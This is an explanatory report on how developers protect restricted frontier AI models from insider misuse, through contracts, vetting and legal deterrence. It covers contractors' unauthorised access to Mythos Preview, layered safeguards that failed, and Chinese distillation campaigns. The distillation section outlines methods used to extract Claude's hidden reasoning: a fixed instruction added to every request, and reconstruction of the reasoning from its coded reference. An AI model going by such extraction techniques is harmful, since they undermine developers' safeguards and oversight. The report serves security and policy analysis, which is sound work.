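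Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. The contractors had gone through a vendor's environment, not the production API that customers use. The Next Web reports that nobody took model weights, reached customer data or broke into the company's core networks.

Anthropic was slow to notice the contractors' access to Mythos Preview but quick to end it. The contractors had had access for more than 200 times as long as the company then took to cut them off. The tip came from outside, and without it the access might well have lasted longer.

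The contractors did get the models' answers. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low, and thezvi agrees that use for biological weapons is unlikely. He worries far more about distillation, in which somebody trains another model on the answers they collect. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it yields roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and clearly improves the other model at high-risk work such as hacking. A program with an API key could have collected that many in two weeks by sending one request every two minutes. Neither commentator reports that the contractors did this.

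These contractors were insiders. They were legitimately employed and had permission to use some of Anthropic's models, but they exceeded that permission. Their motives are not public. If they were merely curious about a famous model, a background check would have found nothing.

Anthropic chose Project Glasswing's partners carefully, but contractors it had never vetted could still reach Mythos Preview through a labelling platform. A developer that wants to keep a model restricted therefore has to list every system that can send the model requests, including systems it does not consider part of the product.

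### The private group in Bloomberg's report

Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that a private online group had been using Mythos Preview without permission. This may be the same event, since the model is the same and the dates fit. Anthropic received its tip in April and cut off the access almost at once, so the contractors' two weeks of access must have started no earlier than the middle of March and ended in April. A reporter's enquiry would also count as an outside tip.

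But a security researcher or a worried colleague could just as easily have sent the tip. Anthropic's disclosure describes a few contractors, not an online group, and neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is connects it with Bloomberg's story. The disclosure and the story seem more likely to describe one event than two, but the link is unproven.

Whether there was one event or two matters for judging the damage. If there was one, a contractor who belonged to the group could have shared the key with people no vendor had screened. "A few contractors" would then describe how the access began, not everyone who used it. If there were two, people had found two unauthorised ways to reach a restricted model within a month of its announcement.

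### Where the layers failed

Anthropic's 2024 plan set out four layers of protection against misuse, each meant to catch what the previous one missed. The table compares the two failures with those layers.

| Layer in the 2024 plan | Filters off for eleven months | Contractors' API key |
|---|---|---|
| Access controls, including vetting | Many vendors could not have screened out a would-be weapon-maker | Contractors with limited access obtained a key to other models |
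| Classifiers that block in real time | Off | Off for biological content on Mythos Preview |
| Later monitoring of conversations | No flags to review | An outsider alerted Anthropic |
| Rapid response | Nothing to respond to until the gap came to light | Worked within 90 minutes |

As with repeated screening checks, layers like these help most if they fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that vetting, blocking and monitoring each miss one hostile person in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one hostile person in a thousand gets past all three. If a single setting turns off both blocking and monitoring, only vetting is left, and one in ten gets through. The contractors' platforms nominally had all these layers, but in practice they had only vetting, which Anthropic had handed to outside vendors.

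The API key shows a similar dependence. Limits on which models a contractor could use were a sensible backup to the vendors' screening, but the platform contractors worked on every day contained the flaw that let them bypass those limits. They had weeks to experiment in a system they were supposed to be using, an advantage an outside hacker would not have had.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic closed both gaps in April 2026 by running the missing classifiers on contractors' traffic and shutting off the route to the API key. It also began counting the human feedback platforms as a source of risk. Its footnote on how easily a threat actor could have been hired covers the period "before April 2026", which suggests that hiring or access at the vendors became stricter that month. However, The Next Web does not report a new screening standard, so it is hard to say whether a hostile applicant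 would have less success today.

Anthropic says it published the failures partly to prompt other developers to look for the same gaps. No rival has released anything comparable about its own safeguards, according to The Next Web. Anthropic's disclosure is therefore poor evidence that its vendors were worse than those of other developers, who may have had the same problem and either not found it or not disclosed it.

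Anthropic is also moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers whose data it currently does not keep. Its reasons are that it has seen attackers use stolen accounts and API keys against the customers who owned them, and that it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. Anthropic does not present the policy as a response to the contractors, but the same reasons apply to them. ai.rud.is expects some heavily regulated customers to leave over the policy.

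Longer records would make it easier to investigate people like the contractors with the API key once someone had reason to suspect them. They would not have shortened the classifier gap, because Anthropic had kept transcripts from the contractors' platforms and for eleven months nothing prompted anyone to search them.

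## What the contracts and terms of service require

A company that wants to use OpenAI's less restricted cyber models must pass its applicant checks and accept the Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum, which OpenAI printed on the programme's application form. The addendum adds terms to the customer's existing contract, either the Services Agreement for business customers or a version the customer has negotiated. The customer's answers on the form also become part of the contract. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak and has replaced the old form with *Request Daybreak Access*, so new customers may see different wording.

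### What the customer promises

In the first of six clauses, the customer "represents and warrants" that its answers on the form are true. A representation is a statement of fact that the other side relies on when it agrees to the contract. A warranty is a promise that the statement is true, and breaking it can lead to a claim for compensation. The customer must also tell OpenAI if its answers change materially. A false answer or an unreported change is a material breach, one serious enough to justify ending the contract.

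The company promises that the answers on the form are correct "in all respects", while the employee who submits it confirms only that they are accurate to the best of the employee's knowledge after reasonable enquiry. An honest mistake by the employee therefore still puts the company in breach. The promise won't stop a front company from lying, but once OpenAI discovers the lie, it can act without showing that anybody misused the model.

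The second clause limits the customer to "legitimate, defensive, and authorized security purposes", and only the customer's own personnel may use the access. The third bans "Cyber Abuse", which includes exploiting flaws, stealing passwords, writing malware and moving from one hacked machine to the next. Read literally, that would ban much of what penetration testers do, so OpenAI exempts authorised testing, malware analysis and similar work, provided that it does not enable real harm, target live systems without permission or give practical help to an abuser.

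OpenAI's help page *Trusted Access for Cyber* has a shorter definition of abuse that also covers dual-use work "in excess of granted authorization". This fits insiders well. For example, an engineer whose employer lets her test its payment system exceeds her authorisation if she then breaks into the personnel files.

The fourth clause, on credentials, is the most important for insider misuse. OpenAI approves specific API keys, user IDs and an organisation ID. The customer may give access only to staff who need it and may not pass the credentials to third parties. It also needs OpenAI's written consent before sharing the model's capabilities with anyone else or selling them. The customer must tell OpenAI immediately if it knows of or reasonably suspects unauthorised use, including use by its own staff for a purpose OpenAI has not approved.

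The customer is also responsible for everything that anyone does with those credentials, and the clause has no exception for theft. Only the customer, not OpenAI, can train the customer's staff, lock its laptops and cancel a key when somebody leaves. That is a reason to hold the customer responsible, though it may seem harsh when the credentials were stolen.

Under the fifth clause, OpenAI can take any action it considers necessary, "in its sole discretion", to protect its services or its business. It can suspend or end access without a refund, ask for more documents, or impose new conditions. It can also seek legal remedies, which are usually money, and equitable remedies, which are usually court orders, such as an order to stop using the model.

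OpenAI's power to suspend access is much narrower under the May 2025 version of its ordinary Services Agreement than it is for restricted models. Under that agreement, OpenAI can suspend access only for a legal requirement, a violation or a security emergency, and it must try to keep the suspension narrow. If one user breaks the rules, OpenAI first asks the customer to suspend that account and steps in only if the customer is slow to act. With a restricted model, OpenAI can cut off the whole organisation on a suspicion, which seems right when a few hours of access could be enough to prepare an attack.

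### Who pays when somebody misuses the model

The last clause is an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses. If someone uses the approved credentials in breach of the addendum and a third party brings a claim against OpenAI as a result, the customer must defend OpenAI and reimburse what it has to pay, including reasonable legal fees. The usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply.

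The addendum's lack of a liability limit mostly exposes the customer to OpenAI's own losses. The OpenAI Services Agreement generally caps what either side can owe at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, but it already exempts indemnities from that cap.

Suppose a customer pays OpenAI $2 million a year, and somebody misuses the customer's access to attack a hospital. The hospital sues OpenAI and wins $10 million, and OpenAI spends another $3 million on its own investigation. The customer owes the $10 million under both the ordinary terms and the addendum. Under the ordinary terms it would normally owe at most $2 million towards the investigation, but under the addendum it could owe the full $3 million if an arbitrator accepted those costs as a recoverable loss.

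The indemnity protects OpenAI, not the hospital. The Services Agreement gives third parties no rights, so the hospital cannot use the contract to demand payment from anyone and has to rely on general law. If it never finds out which model the attacker used, it will probably not sue OpenAI, and the customer will then owe nothing under the indemnity. The indemnity is also worth only as much as the customer can pay. A large bank could pay $10 million, but a testing firm with a dozen staff would probably go bankrupt before paying that much.

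### Extra limits for government access

Government customers accept three more clauses. One sets the defensive scope described earlier. Another bans offensive operations, sabotage, phishing and improving malware, among other things. A military agency therefore may not use this access to attack a foreign network, even if its own country's law allows it.

The third clause excludes general corporate security, commercial product development, resale, proxying (passing other people's requests through an approved account) and embedding (building the model into another product). OpenAI limits contractors to the approved government work. For example, a contractor could use the access to find flaws in an agency's network, but not in the contractor's own payroll system unless the approved scope included that system.

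These limits are stricter on paper than those on ordinary commercial access, but OpenAI has less power to enforce them. The addendum exempts government bodies from the indemnity where the law forbids them to agree to one. In a version of the Services Agreement that the US government's purchasing agency approved on 30 April 2026, OpenAI dropped the customer's indemnity altogether and gave up the right to suspend a federal customer merely for breaking the rules. OpenAI can still suspend one when the law requires it or in a security emergency, but only for as long as reasonably necessary.

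In the ordinary agreement, a security emergency includes any use that could reasonably create a credible risk of harm, so OpenAI could probably still stop a dangerous user at an agency. But if the agency objected, the dispute would go through a special process for government contracts, and OpenAI would have to keep performing the contract in the meantime. If the agency had also accepted the addendum, OpenAI would have a wider power to suspend, but it is not obvious which document would prevail.

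### How the ordinary terms compare

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban users from breaking into other people's systems, developing weapons and bypassing safeguards. OpenAI can grant a particular partner an exception, which covers only that partner, the approved use and the agreed conditions. A bank with an exception, for example, cannot pass it on to its software supplier. Any business that lets third parties reach OpenAI's models directly needs prior approval.

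The policies also restrict distillation. A user may not train a substitute for OpenAI's models on those models' output, whether directly, on behalf of someone else or through someone else. The ban therefore covers a rival that pays a small firm to collect the answers and then says it never had an account.

Anthropic's ordinary terms are broadly similar. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, a collection of contracts for models that Amazon's cloud business offers, includes an August 2025 version of them.

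| | OpenAI, ordinary business terms | OpenAI, addendum for restricted access | Anthropic, ordinary terms on Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use the account | Anyone the customer authorises, with one person per login | The customer's own personnel with a valid need | The customer and its users |
| When the customer must report | Promptly, once it knows of unauthorised access | Immediately, on knowledge or reasonable suspicion | Promptly, once it believes somebody has compromised the account |
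| When the developer may suspend access | Legal requirement, violation or security emergency | Whenever OpenAI considers it necessary | Several grounds, including a reasonable belief that a user broke the rules |
| Usual cap on what the customer owes | One year's fees, except for indemnities | None | One year's fees, except for indemnities |

Anthropic's customers must also answer reasonable requests to verify who they are and how they use the service. Cohere, a Canadian developer whose terms AWS publishes alongside Anthropic's, is more explicit than either company about credentials. It treats any use of a customer's login as use by the customer, and any user's breach as the customer's breach. The customer must report such a breach immediately and follow Cohere's instructions, which may include blocking the user's access.

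### What is not public

Anthropic has not published the terms for its restricted models. Its *Service Specific Terms* contain one paragraph on trusted access, under which applicants see any additional terms before they get access and must accept them. Anthropic may suspend or end a customer's access, with whatever notice those unpublished terms provide. Anthropic's index of legal documents includes no agreement for Project Glasswing or the Cyber Verification Program, so outsiders cannot tell whether its partners also face unlimited liability.

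Some of what is known about Glasswing's terms comes from a complaint to Anthropic by Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos*, he wrote that no organisation should be "contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks. A partner that finds a flaw in widely used software needs to tell the other companies that run it, and strict confidentiality can delay the repair. Anthropic has since relaxed the restrictions so that partners can share their findings more widely.

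OpenAI is only slightly more open. Its public *Terms & policies* index lists neither the addendum nor a separate Cyber Abuse Policy, so a reader would have to find the addendum through the application form. Large customers can also sign their own enterprise agreements, which stay private, and a bank, for example, may have negotiated the cap back into its contract.

### From the developer to the person at the keyboard

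When OpenAI contracts with an organisation, the person who misuses the model may never have signed anything with OpenAI. In general, only the parties to a contract owe each other the duties in it, a principle lawyers call privity of contract. The developer xAI's business terms state explicitly that they create no direct contract with its customers' end users, and the customer remains responsible instead. A lone researcher who applies for Daybreak Blue is in a different position because she deals with OpenAI herself.

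Each organisation therefore has to pass the rules on to the next one. A flow-down clause requires a company to put the same duties into its own contracts with staff and subcontractors. OpenAI's Services Agreement has such a clause for confidential information, and anyone who receives that information must accept restrictions at least as strict as the agreement's. The addendum has no equivalent clause for using the model. The partner must ensure that its people follow the rules and is responsible if they don't, but it does not have to show OpenAI that any of them has read the rules.

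| Link | What connects the two | How it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Developer to partner | Services Agreement and addendum | The partner lies on the form or has no money to pay a claim |
| Partner to subcontractor | A private contract between them | The contract leaves out the limits on the model, or OpenAI never agreed to the subcontractor |
| Subcontractor to worker | An employment or freelance contract | Nobody tells the worker about the limits |
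| Worker to an outsider who borrows the login | Usually nothing | The outsider has made no promise to anyone |

Subcontractors are the weakest part of this chain. OpenAI counts consultants and agents among a customer's possible users in its ordinary terms, but in the addendum it allows only the customer's "own personnel", without defining the phrase. A freelance tester working inside the partner's team might qualify. A separate firm's staff probably do not, so the partner would need OpenAI's written consent before giving that firm access. A hurried manager might miss the difference, since the subcontractor's engineers may already have accounts on the partner's other systems.

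Reports of misuse have to go back up the same chain. A worker tells her supervisor at the subcontractor, the subcontractor tells the partner, and the partner tells OpenAI, whose contract obliges only the partner to report. If the supervisor keeps quiet to protect the firm's business, OpenAI may never learn of the misuse. Claims for money also have to proceed one contract at a time. OpenAI can claim from the partner, but the partner can recover the money from its subcontractor only if their contract or the general law allows it, and the individual at the end of the chain can rarely pay much.

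The contractors who obtained an Anthropic API key were employees of outside vendors, at the end of a chain like this. Anthropic's contracts with those vendors are not public, so it is not publicly known whether the vendors had to report misuse. Anthropic learned of the misuse from an outside tip.

### What contracts do well

The most useful right a contract gives the developer is the right to suspend access quickly. The addendum lets OpenAI suspend a partner before investigating, without going to court or proving which employee was using the model. Without it, a partner suspended by mistake could argue that OpenAI had broken its promise to provide the service.

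Contracts also give partners a reason to spend money on security before anything goes wrong. A security chief who wants hardware keys for 25 engineers can tell the finance director that the company has accepted unlimited liability for their logins. According to its onboarding guide, OpenAI tells customers to keep Daybreak in a separate workspace for internal security work and issues API keys for a particular project. These arrangements make it easier to identify whose key has been misused.

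Developers often need contract terms that allow monitoring too, because many business customers have negotiated zero data retention, under which the developer does not keep their questions or the model's answers. Anthropic's public terms let it designate certain models as "Covered Models" and then keep and review records of how customers use them, even if it previously promised otherwise. OpenAI does not include zero data retention in trusted access by default.

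Partners can watch their own staff as well. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), a customer's administrators may be able to suspend users and, on the Enterprise plan, read their content and usage logs. The customer must get any consent it needs from its staff. After ending a contract, OpenAI normally deletes the customer's content within 30 days, but the OpenAI Services Agreement lets it keep abusive content and share information about that content where reasonably necessary to protect others. OpenAI could use that right to warn the target of an attack.

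The right to audit is weaker. The addendum does not expressly let OpenAI inspect a partner's offices or read its security logs. The only audit provision in the Services Agreement lets customers ask once a year for an independent auditor's report on OpenAI. OpenAI can still demand documents from a partner and make further access depend on new requirements, which could presumably include an inspection. But OpenAI has to ask first, and a partner that wants to hide something can choose what to send.

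A partner that reports a suspicion risks losing access without a refund and facing a claim with no cap, so it has a reason to wait until it is certain, even though waiting is itself a breach. The duty to report also begins only when the partner knows or reasonably suspects something. The addendum does not expressly require it to look, so a company that never reads its logs will seldom have anything to report. OpenAI could fix both problems fairly easily by requiring regular log reviews and promising lenient treatment to partners that report early.

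### A borrowed login

Suppose that Dana, a security engineer at an approved bank, has access to Daybreak Red. Her friend Tom, a freelancer who looks for software flaws, can't get his own access because OpenAI does not accept individuals for Red. One Monday Dana lends him her login. On Wednesday he uses the model to attack a hospital's booking system without permission, and the system goes down for two days. A week later, the bank's security team notices sign-ins to Dana's account from a city where she does not live.

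The bank is in breach from Monday, before Tom has typed anything, because an approved credential has reached a third party. Dana's login also has two users, which the Services Agreement forbids. Tom's first request breaks the rule that only the bank's personnel may use the access. His attack on the hospital also breaches the Cyber Abuse clause and the ordinary usage policies. The bank is responsible to OpenAI for all of this, although its managers knew nothing about it. Dana has probably broken her employer's rules. Tom has made no promise to OpenAI or the bank, though he has very likely committed a crime.

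Dana has known about the loan since Monday, but the addendum makes the bank, not her personally, responsible for telling OpenAI. The bank must report as soon as the strange sign-ins give it reasonable grounds for suspicion, even if its internal inquiry is unfinished. OpenAI can then suspend Dana's account, or the whole bank's access if it doubts that she was the only one involved.

If the hospital loses $3 million and recovers it from OpenAI, the bank has to reimburse OpenAI for that amount and its reasonable legal fees. The bank can try to recover the money from Dana, who almost certainly does not have it. If the hospital sues only the bank, the indemnity does not apply. If the hospital never traces the attack, it bears the loss itself.

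None of these clauses stops Tom during the nine days before anybody notices, because Dana's login works and the model answers him as it would answer her. The contract could have helped only before then, if the bank had taken its liability seriously enough to warn Dana that she could be fired for lending her login, or to give her a hardware key that she would have had to lend along with it. If Tom had used the model only to test his own website, the bank would still have been in breach from Monday, but probably nobody would ever have found out.

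## Whether a breach can be punished

Contracts and criminal laws protect a restricted model mainly by making people afraid to misuse it. Before anybody can punish a breach, somebody has to notice it, work out who did it and get hold of that person. The expected cost of breaking the rules is therefore

chance of detection × chance of naming the culprit × chance of reaching them × penalty,

where each chance assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. A penalty deters if this cost is greater than the gain.

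Suppose a developer has a 50% chance of noticing a breach, a 60% chance of then identifying the culprit and a 90% chance of then making them pay. The culprit would pay in 27% of cases, so a $2 million penalty would have an expected cost of $540,000. An engineer who cares only about money would refuse $100,000 for her login but accept $1 million.

At these odds, the penalty has to be about 3.7 times the gain to deter a breach, and few employees could pay that much. If the engineer owns only $300,000, a $2 million judgment can take no more than that, and her expected cost falls to $81,000. Prison and a ruined career do not depend on her savings, so criminal law can deter people who have too little money to be worth suing.

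The formula assumes that people know the odds and weigh them calmly. Research on ordinary crime generally finds that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. The formula also applies poorly to someone who wants to release a pathogen and expects to die doing it.

### Applying this to the four threats

The numbers in this table are again only illustrations.

| Who breaks the rules | Detected | Named | Reached | Expected cost of a $2 million penalty |
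|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious insider | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | $540,000 |
| Coerced insider | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | $540,000 |
| Thief with a stolen credential | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | $30,000 |
| Planted agent who has gone home | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.01 | $6,000 |

Penalties work best against malicious insiders, who usually live within reach of a court and have jobs to lose. Their employers are even easier for a court to reach, and an employer that is liable for what its staff do has a reason to watch them.

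A thief with a stolen credential is much harder to identify, because the developer's logs point to the credential's owner. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters stole one organisation's AI keys from its software vendors. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other targets, including a French retail chain. Tracing that key would have led an investigator to the organisation it was stolen from. Malicious insiders can also take advantage of this by claiming that someone stole their key.

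A coerced insider weighs the penalty against the cost of refusing. Suppose she would give up $5 million to keep her parents safe and thinks the threat against them has an even chance of being real. Refusing costs her $2.5 million on average, and obeying costs $540,000. The penalty would have to exceed about $9.3 million to change her mind, which is more than she could ever pay. The coercer can also act next week, whereas a lawsuit may take years or never come.

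A harsher penalty can help someone who is coercing an insider. After the insider's first small breach, the coercer can threaten to report her unless she commits a larger one. Leniency for insiders and partner firms that report early would probably protect the model better.

The police can arrest a planted agent at his desk, so his chance of being arrested may be high until he leaves the country. The officer who directs him from abroad can stay where they cannot arrest him. The United States can still freeze that officer's American property, as the US Treasury Department did with Zhou Shuai, a hacker and data broker in Shanghai, and his company. The State Department also announced reward offers, according to MLex's *Chinese data broker sanctioned by US for hacking infrastructure networks* (2025). But a hacker who keeps his money and takes his holidays outside the United States loses little,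 and the state he works for may pay him more than he loses.

### How Linwei Ding copied Google's designs

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres, so he had legitimate access to what he took. He copied designs for Google's own AI chips and network cards, and for the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, but he did not take model weights. He had signed an employment agreement to keep such information "in strict confidence", according to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025).

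Starting on 21 May 2022, Ding pasted text and screenshots from internal documents into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal Google account. By May 2023 he had uploaded more than 1,200 documents, or over 14,000 pages, according to The Wire China. Prosecutors said 2,425 of those pages contained trade secrets.

Google had monitoring software to catch this, but copying through Notes removed the authors' names and folder locations that the software used to recognise confidential files. The company also recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day. Ding uploaded his 1,200 documents over a year, and even if he had uploaded them all in one day, they would have been one in 5,000 of that day's events.

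Meanwhile Rongshu, a start-up in Beijing, offered Ding the job of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. Its chairman asked him whether a Google library had confidentiality requirements. Ding, who evidently knew about the rules he had signed, answered that the documents did, but that knowledge did not once a person had left the job.

Ding left Rongshu in 2023, founded his own company, Zhisuan, and applied to MiraclePlus, a Beijing investment firm that trains and funds new companies. MiraclePlus wanted references, and prosecutors say he set up a Gmail account in the name of a Google vice president who had never met him and used it to vouch for himself.

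Google almost caught Ding in early December 2023, when it noticed that he had uploaded 66 files to another personal account. An investigator called him on 8 December. Ding, who was in China, said he had no other job and signed a statement that he had deleted all the confidential material he held. The investigator closed the case without finding the earlier uploads. That week, an intern was swiping Ding's badge at his California office. Google's system for flagging mismatches between badge and laptop locations failed to flag this one.

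An outside tip exposed Ding, as one later exposed the contractors who were using Mythos Preview. In late December someone told Google that Ding had presented his company to investors in Beijing a month earlier. Google suspended his network access within an hour and then found the uploads in his activity history, more than 19 months after he made the first one.

Identifying the culprit was then easy, because the logs tied the files to Ding's laptop. He deleted thousands of PDFs from it the next morning, before Google locked it, and the logs recorded that too. But he nearly left the country before he could be stopped. Google referred the case to the FBI on 5 January 2024, and agents broke down his door and took his passport on the 6th. He had booked a one-way flight to Beijing for the 7th, and once there he would probably have been beyond the reach of an American court.

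### From fourteen convictions to a short sentence

Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft, based on more than 500 files, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. They later charged him with seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, a more serious crime that requires a link to a foreign government.

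Ding's lawyers told the jury that he had taken notes for his own use. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the files to anybody, or opened them after uploading them to his Gmail account. An expert for the defence found it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system from the documents. The jury took less than three hours to convict him on all 14 counts in January 2026. The FBI called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

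Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's espionage convictions on 20 August, less than seven months after the verdict, for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge as saying the evidence showed a theft that was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Ding had told investors about China's national AI policies and applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, but this was not enough to sustain the convictions.

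The theft convictions stood because that crime does not require a link to a foreign state, as The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains. Intelligence services take care to hide their links to planted agents, so prosecutors will often struggle to win the heavier penalty for espionage, which was written for such cases. This makes planted agents harder to deter.

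Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year minus one day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) gives these figures and reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports a fine of $25,000. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

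Courts have punished other thieves more harshly. A judge in Los Angeles sentenced the engineer Chenguang Gong to 46 months in prison and fined him $100,000 for stealing missile-detection technology, according to the US Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*.

Ding's financial penalty was small compared with what he stood to gain. MiraclePlus normally paid $300,000 for 7% of a company, which would have valued Zhisuan at about $4.3 million on paper. The restitution and fine come to roughly 5% of that. He also faces prison and could lose his right to live in the United States, so few engineers with a comfortable job would want the same outcome. But someone already planning to move abroad might be less deterred. The sentence also came more than four years after the first upload, while a restricted model may stay ahead of freely available ones for only half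 a year.

### Suing the company that benefits

An employer can also sue, and it may do better to sue the thief's new company than the thief. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving car project, took thousands of files before he left in 2016 to found a company that Uber then bought. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, sued Uber in 2017. Uber settled a few days into the trial in February 2018. It gave Waymo a stake in Uber then worth about $245 million and agreed not to use Waymo's confidential information in its own vehicles.

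Levandowski pleaded guilty in a separate criminal case. The judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, fined him $95,000 and ordered him to pay Waymo $756,499, according to the US Department of Justice. The judge called the offense "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen". Levandowski never served the prison sentence because President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

Waymo got more than 300 times as much from Uber as the criminal court ordered Levandowski to pay. The threat of such a suit gives a rival a strong reason to check what its new engineers bring with them. The threat works against a company like Uber, which was rich and did business in California. A suit against Rongshu or Zhisuan would have been far less promising, because an American court probably could not have seized much from either.

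### What the law adds to a contract

Trade-secret law, unlike a contract, applies to outsiders who knowingly acquire or use a stolen secret. In the United States, the owner can ask a court to stop them and to award damages for the loss, plus up to twice that amount if they acted wilfully. The information must be valuable because it is secret, and the owner must have taken reasonable steps to protect it. Contracts and access controls help prove that the owner took those steps, which is presumably why the indictment of Ding lists Google's guards, logs and signed agreements at length.

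This law applies well to model weights but poorly to misuse through authorised access. A partner's engineer who gets a restricted model to write attack code has not necessarily learned any of the developer's secrets.

Computer-misuse law has a similar gap. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to enter a computer system without permission, which covers a thief with a stolen API key. But in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which involved a policeman who searched a licence-plate database for money, the Supreme Court ruled that the Act does not cover people who misuse information they are allowed to obtain. An approved engineer who asks a restricted model a forbidden question therefore probably does not break this law by asking, though she does if she uses the answer to hack somebody.

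Export-control law can make it a crime to give controlled technology to a foreigner without a licence, even inside the United States. A wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors do not have to show that the recipient works for a government, the point on which the espionage case against Ding failed. But export law covers only what the government has decided to control, and it restricts honest users too, as the June directive on Mythos 5 did.

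The law firm Foley & Lardner points out in *The First Use of Economic Sanctions to Target Intellectual Property Theft* that lawsuits and prosecutions are often not enough when the thief or the beneficiary is abroad. A US law signed in January 2023 lets the government impose sanctions on foreigners who commit or benefit from significant trade-secret theft. The government first used it in February 2026, in a case connected with Peter Williams, a former executive of the defence company L3Harris who had pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets. Arab News reports in *US imposes cyber-related sanctions on Russian, UAE individuals and entities* (2026) that the targets of the sanctions had acquired and distributed harmful cyber tools.

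In October the State Department used the same law to sanction five Chinese firms: Zhisuan, MiraclePlus's management company and three related investment entities (IANS, *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft*, 2026). Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds (China Money Network, *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*, 2026). Beijing said it strongly opposed the sanctions (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026).

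These sanctions reach people beyond the jurisdiction of American courts. They are also imprecise, because prosecutors had argued that Ding deceived MiraclePlus as well as Google. Other Chinese investors now have a reason to question a founder more closely if he offers to rebuild his employer's technology, but the sanctions will have little effect on investors who never wanted American money.

### Copying Claude's answers

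Terms of service are hardest to enforce against a foreign company that signs up under false names. Anthropic bars companies in China from using its models and bans customers from training rival models on its models' answers, a practice called distillation. In September 2026 it accused seven Chinese AI developers of doing so anyway. The table gives Anthropic's figures for the five companies whose traffic it counted.

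| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not stated |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one operation |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

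Even Xiaomi's total is 40 times the roughly 10,000 transcripts that Anthropic considers enough for a successful attack, and Alibaba's is about 15,000 times that number. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, while MiniMax used a shell company to run a service that resold access to American models.

The copiers particularly wanted the reasoning that Claude works through before it answers. Alibaba's operators made Claude write out this reasoning by adding a fixed instruction to every request, then used the transcripts to train Alibaba's Qwen models. Moonshot instead used the coded reference that Claude normally returns in place of its full reasoning. It saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into the reasoning.

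Moonshot also passed its own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its Kimi model, almost 300,000 times in ten days. These customers did not know they were using Claude, so Anthropic's terms could not have deterred them.

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and its report includes no replies from them. Anthropic attributes the campaigns to particular companies "with high confidence", but outsiders cannot check most of the evidence.

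If Anthropic is right, it detected the copying and named the companies responsible, which are the first two steps of the calculation. But it had little power over them beyond closing accounts. When it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. If each account cost, say, $50 to set up, the ban cost Alibaba about $250,000, which is trivial for a company that trains leading AI models.

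The law does not help much either. A court might enforce the terms against a copier with assets in America, but Anthropic's report describes no lawsuits. It is hard to argue that answers Anthropic sells to the public are trade secrets, although the hidden reasoning is a better candidate. The copiers' use of stolen API keys looks like a plain computer crime, but the police would have to find the people who used them. According to The Next Web, the White House has promised to share intelligence on distillation with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but this helps detect copying more than punish it.

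Anthropic has mostly responded by making copying harder. It runs classifiers to detect distillation, gives users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, and requires identity checks for suspicious accounts. Since Fable 5.1, it has also stopped new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a common way to extract the reasoning.

There is some evidence that safeguards against copying a model's skills work. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's strongest public model, but gave up after the safeguards spoiled its results. Its staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, whose safeguards they judged to be weaker, and could still copy similar skills from those.

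Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. People who want to copy a model can open thousands of ordinary accounts with disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards, but they cannot use these to enter a programme that checks each organisation. They would need to deceive the vetters, recruit an insider or steal a partner's key, and an approved account that sent millions of requests would be easy to notice. Approval is therefore a better barrier to mass copying than the threat of punishment, at least while the public models are good enough to be worth copying.

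## Screening staff against planted, bribed and coerced employees

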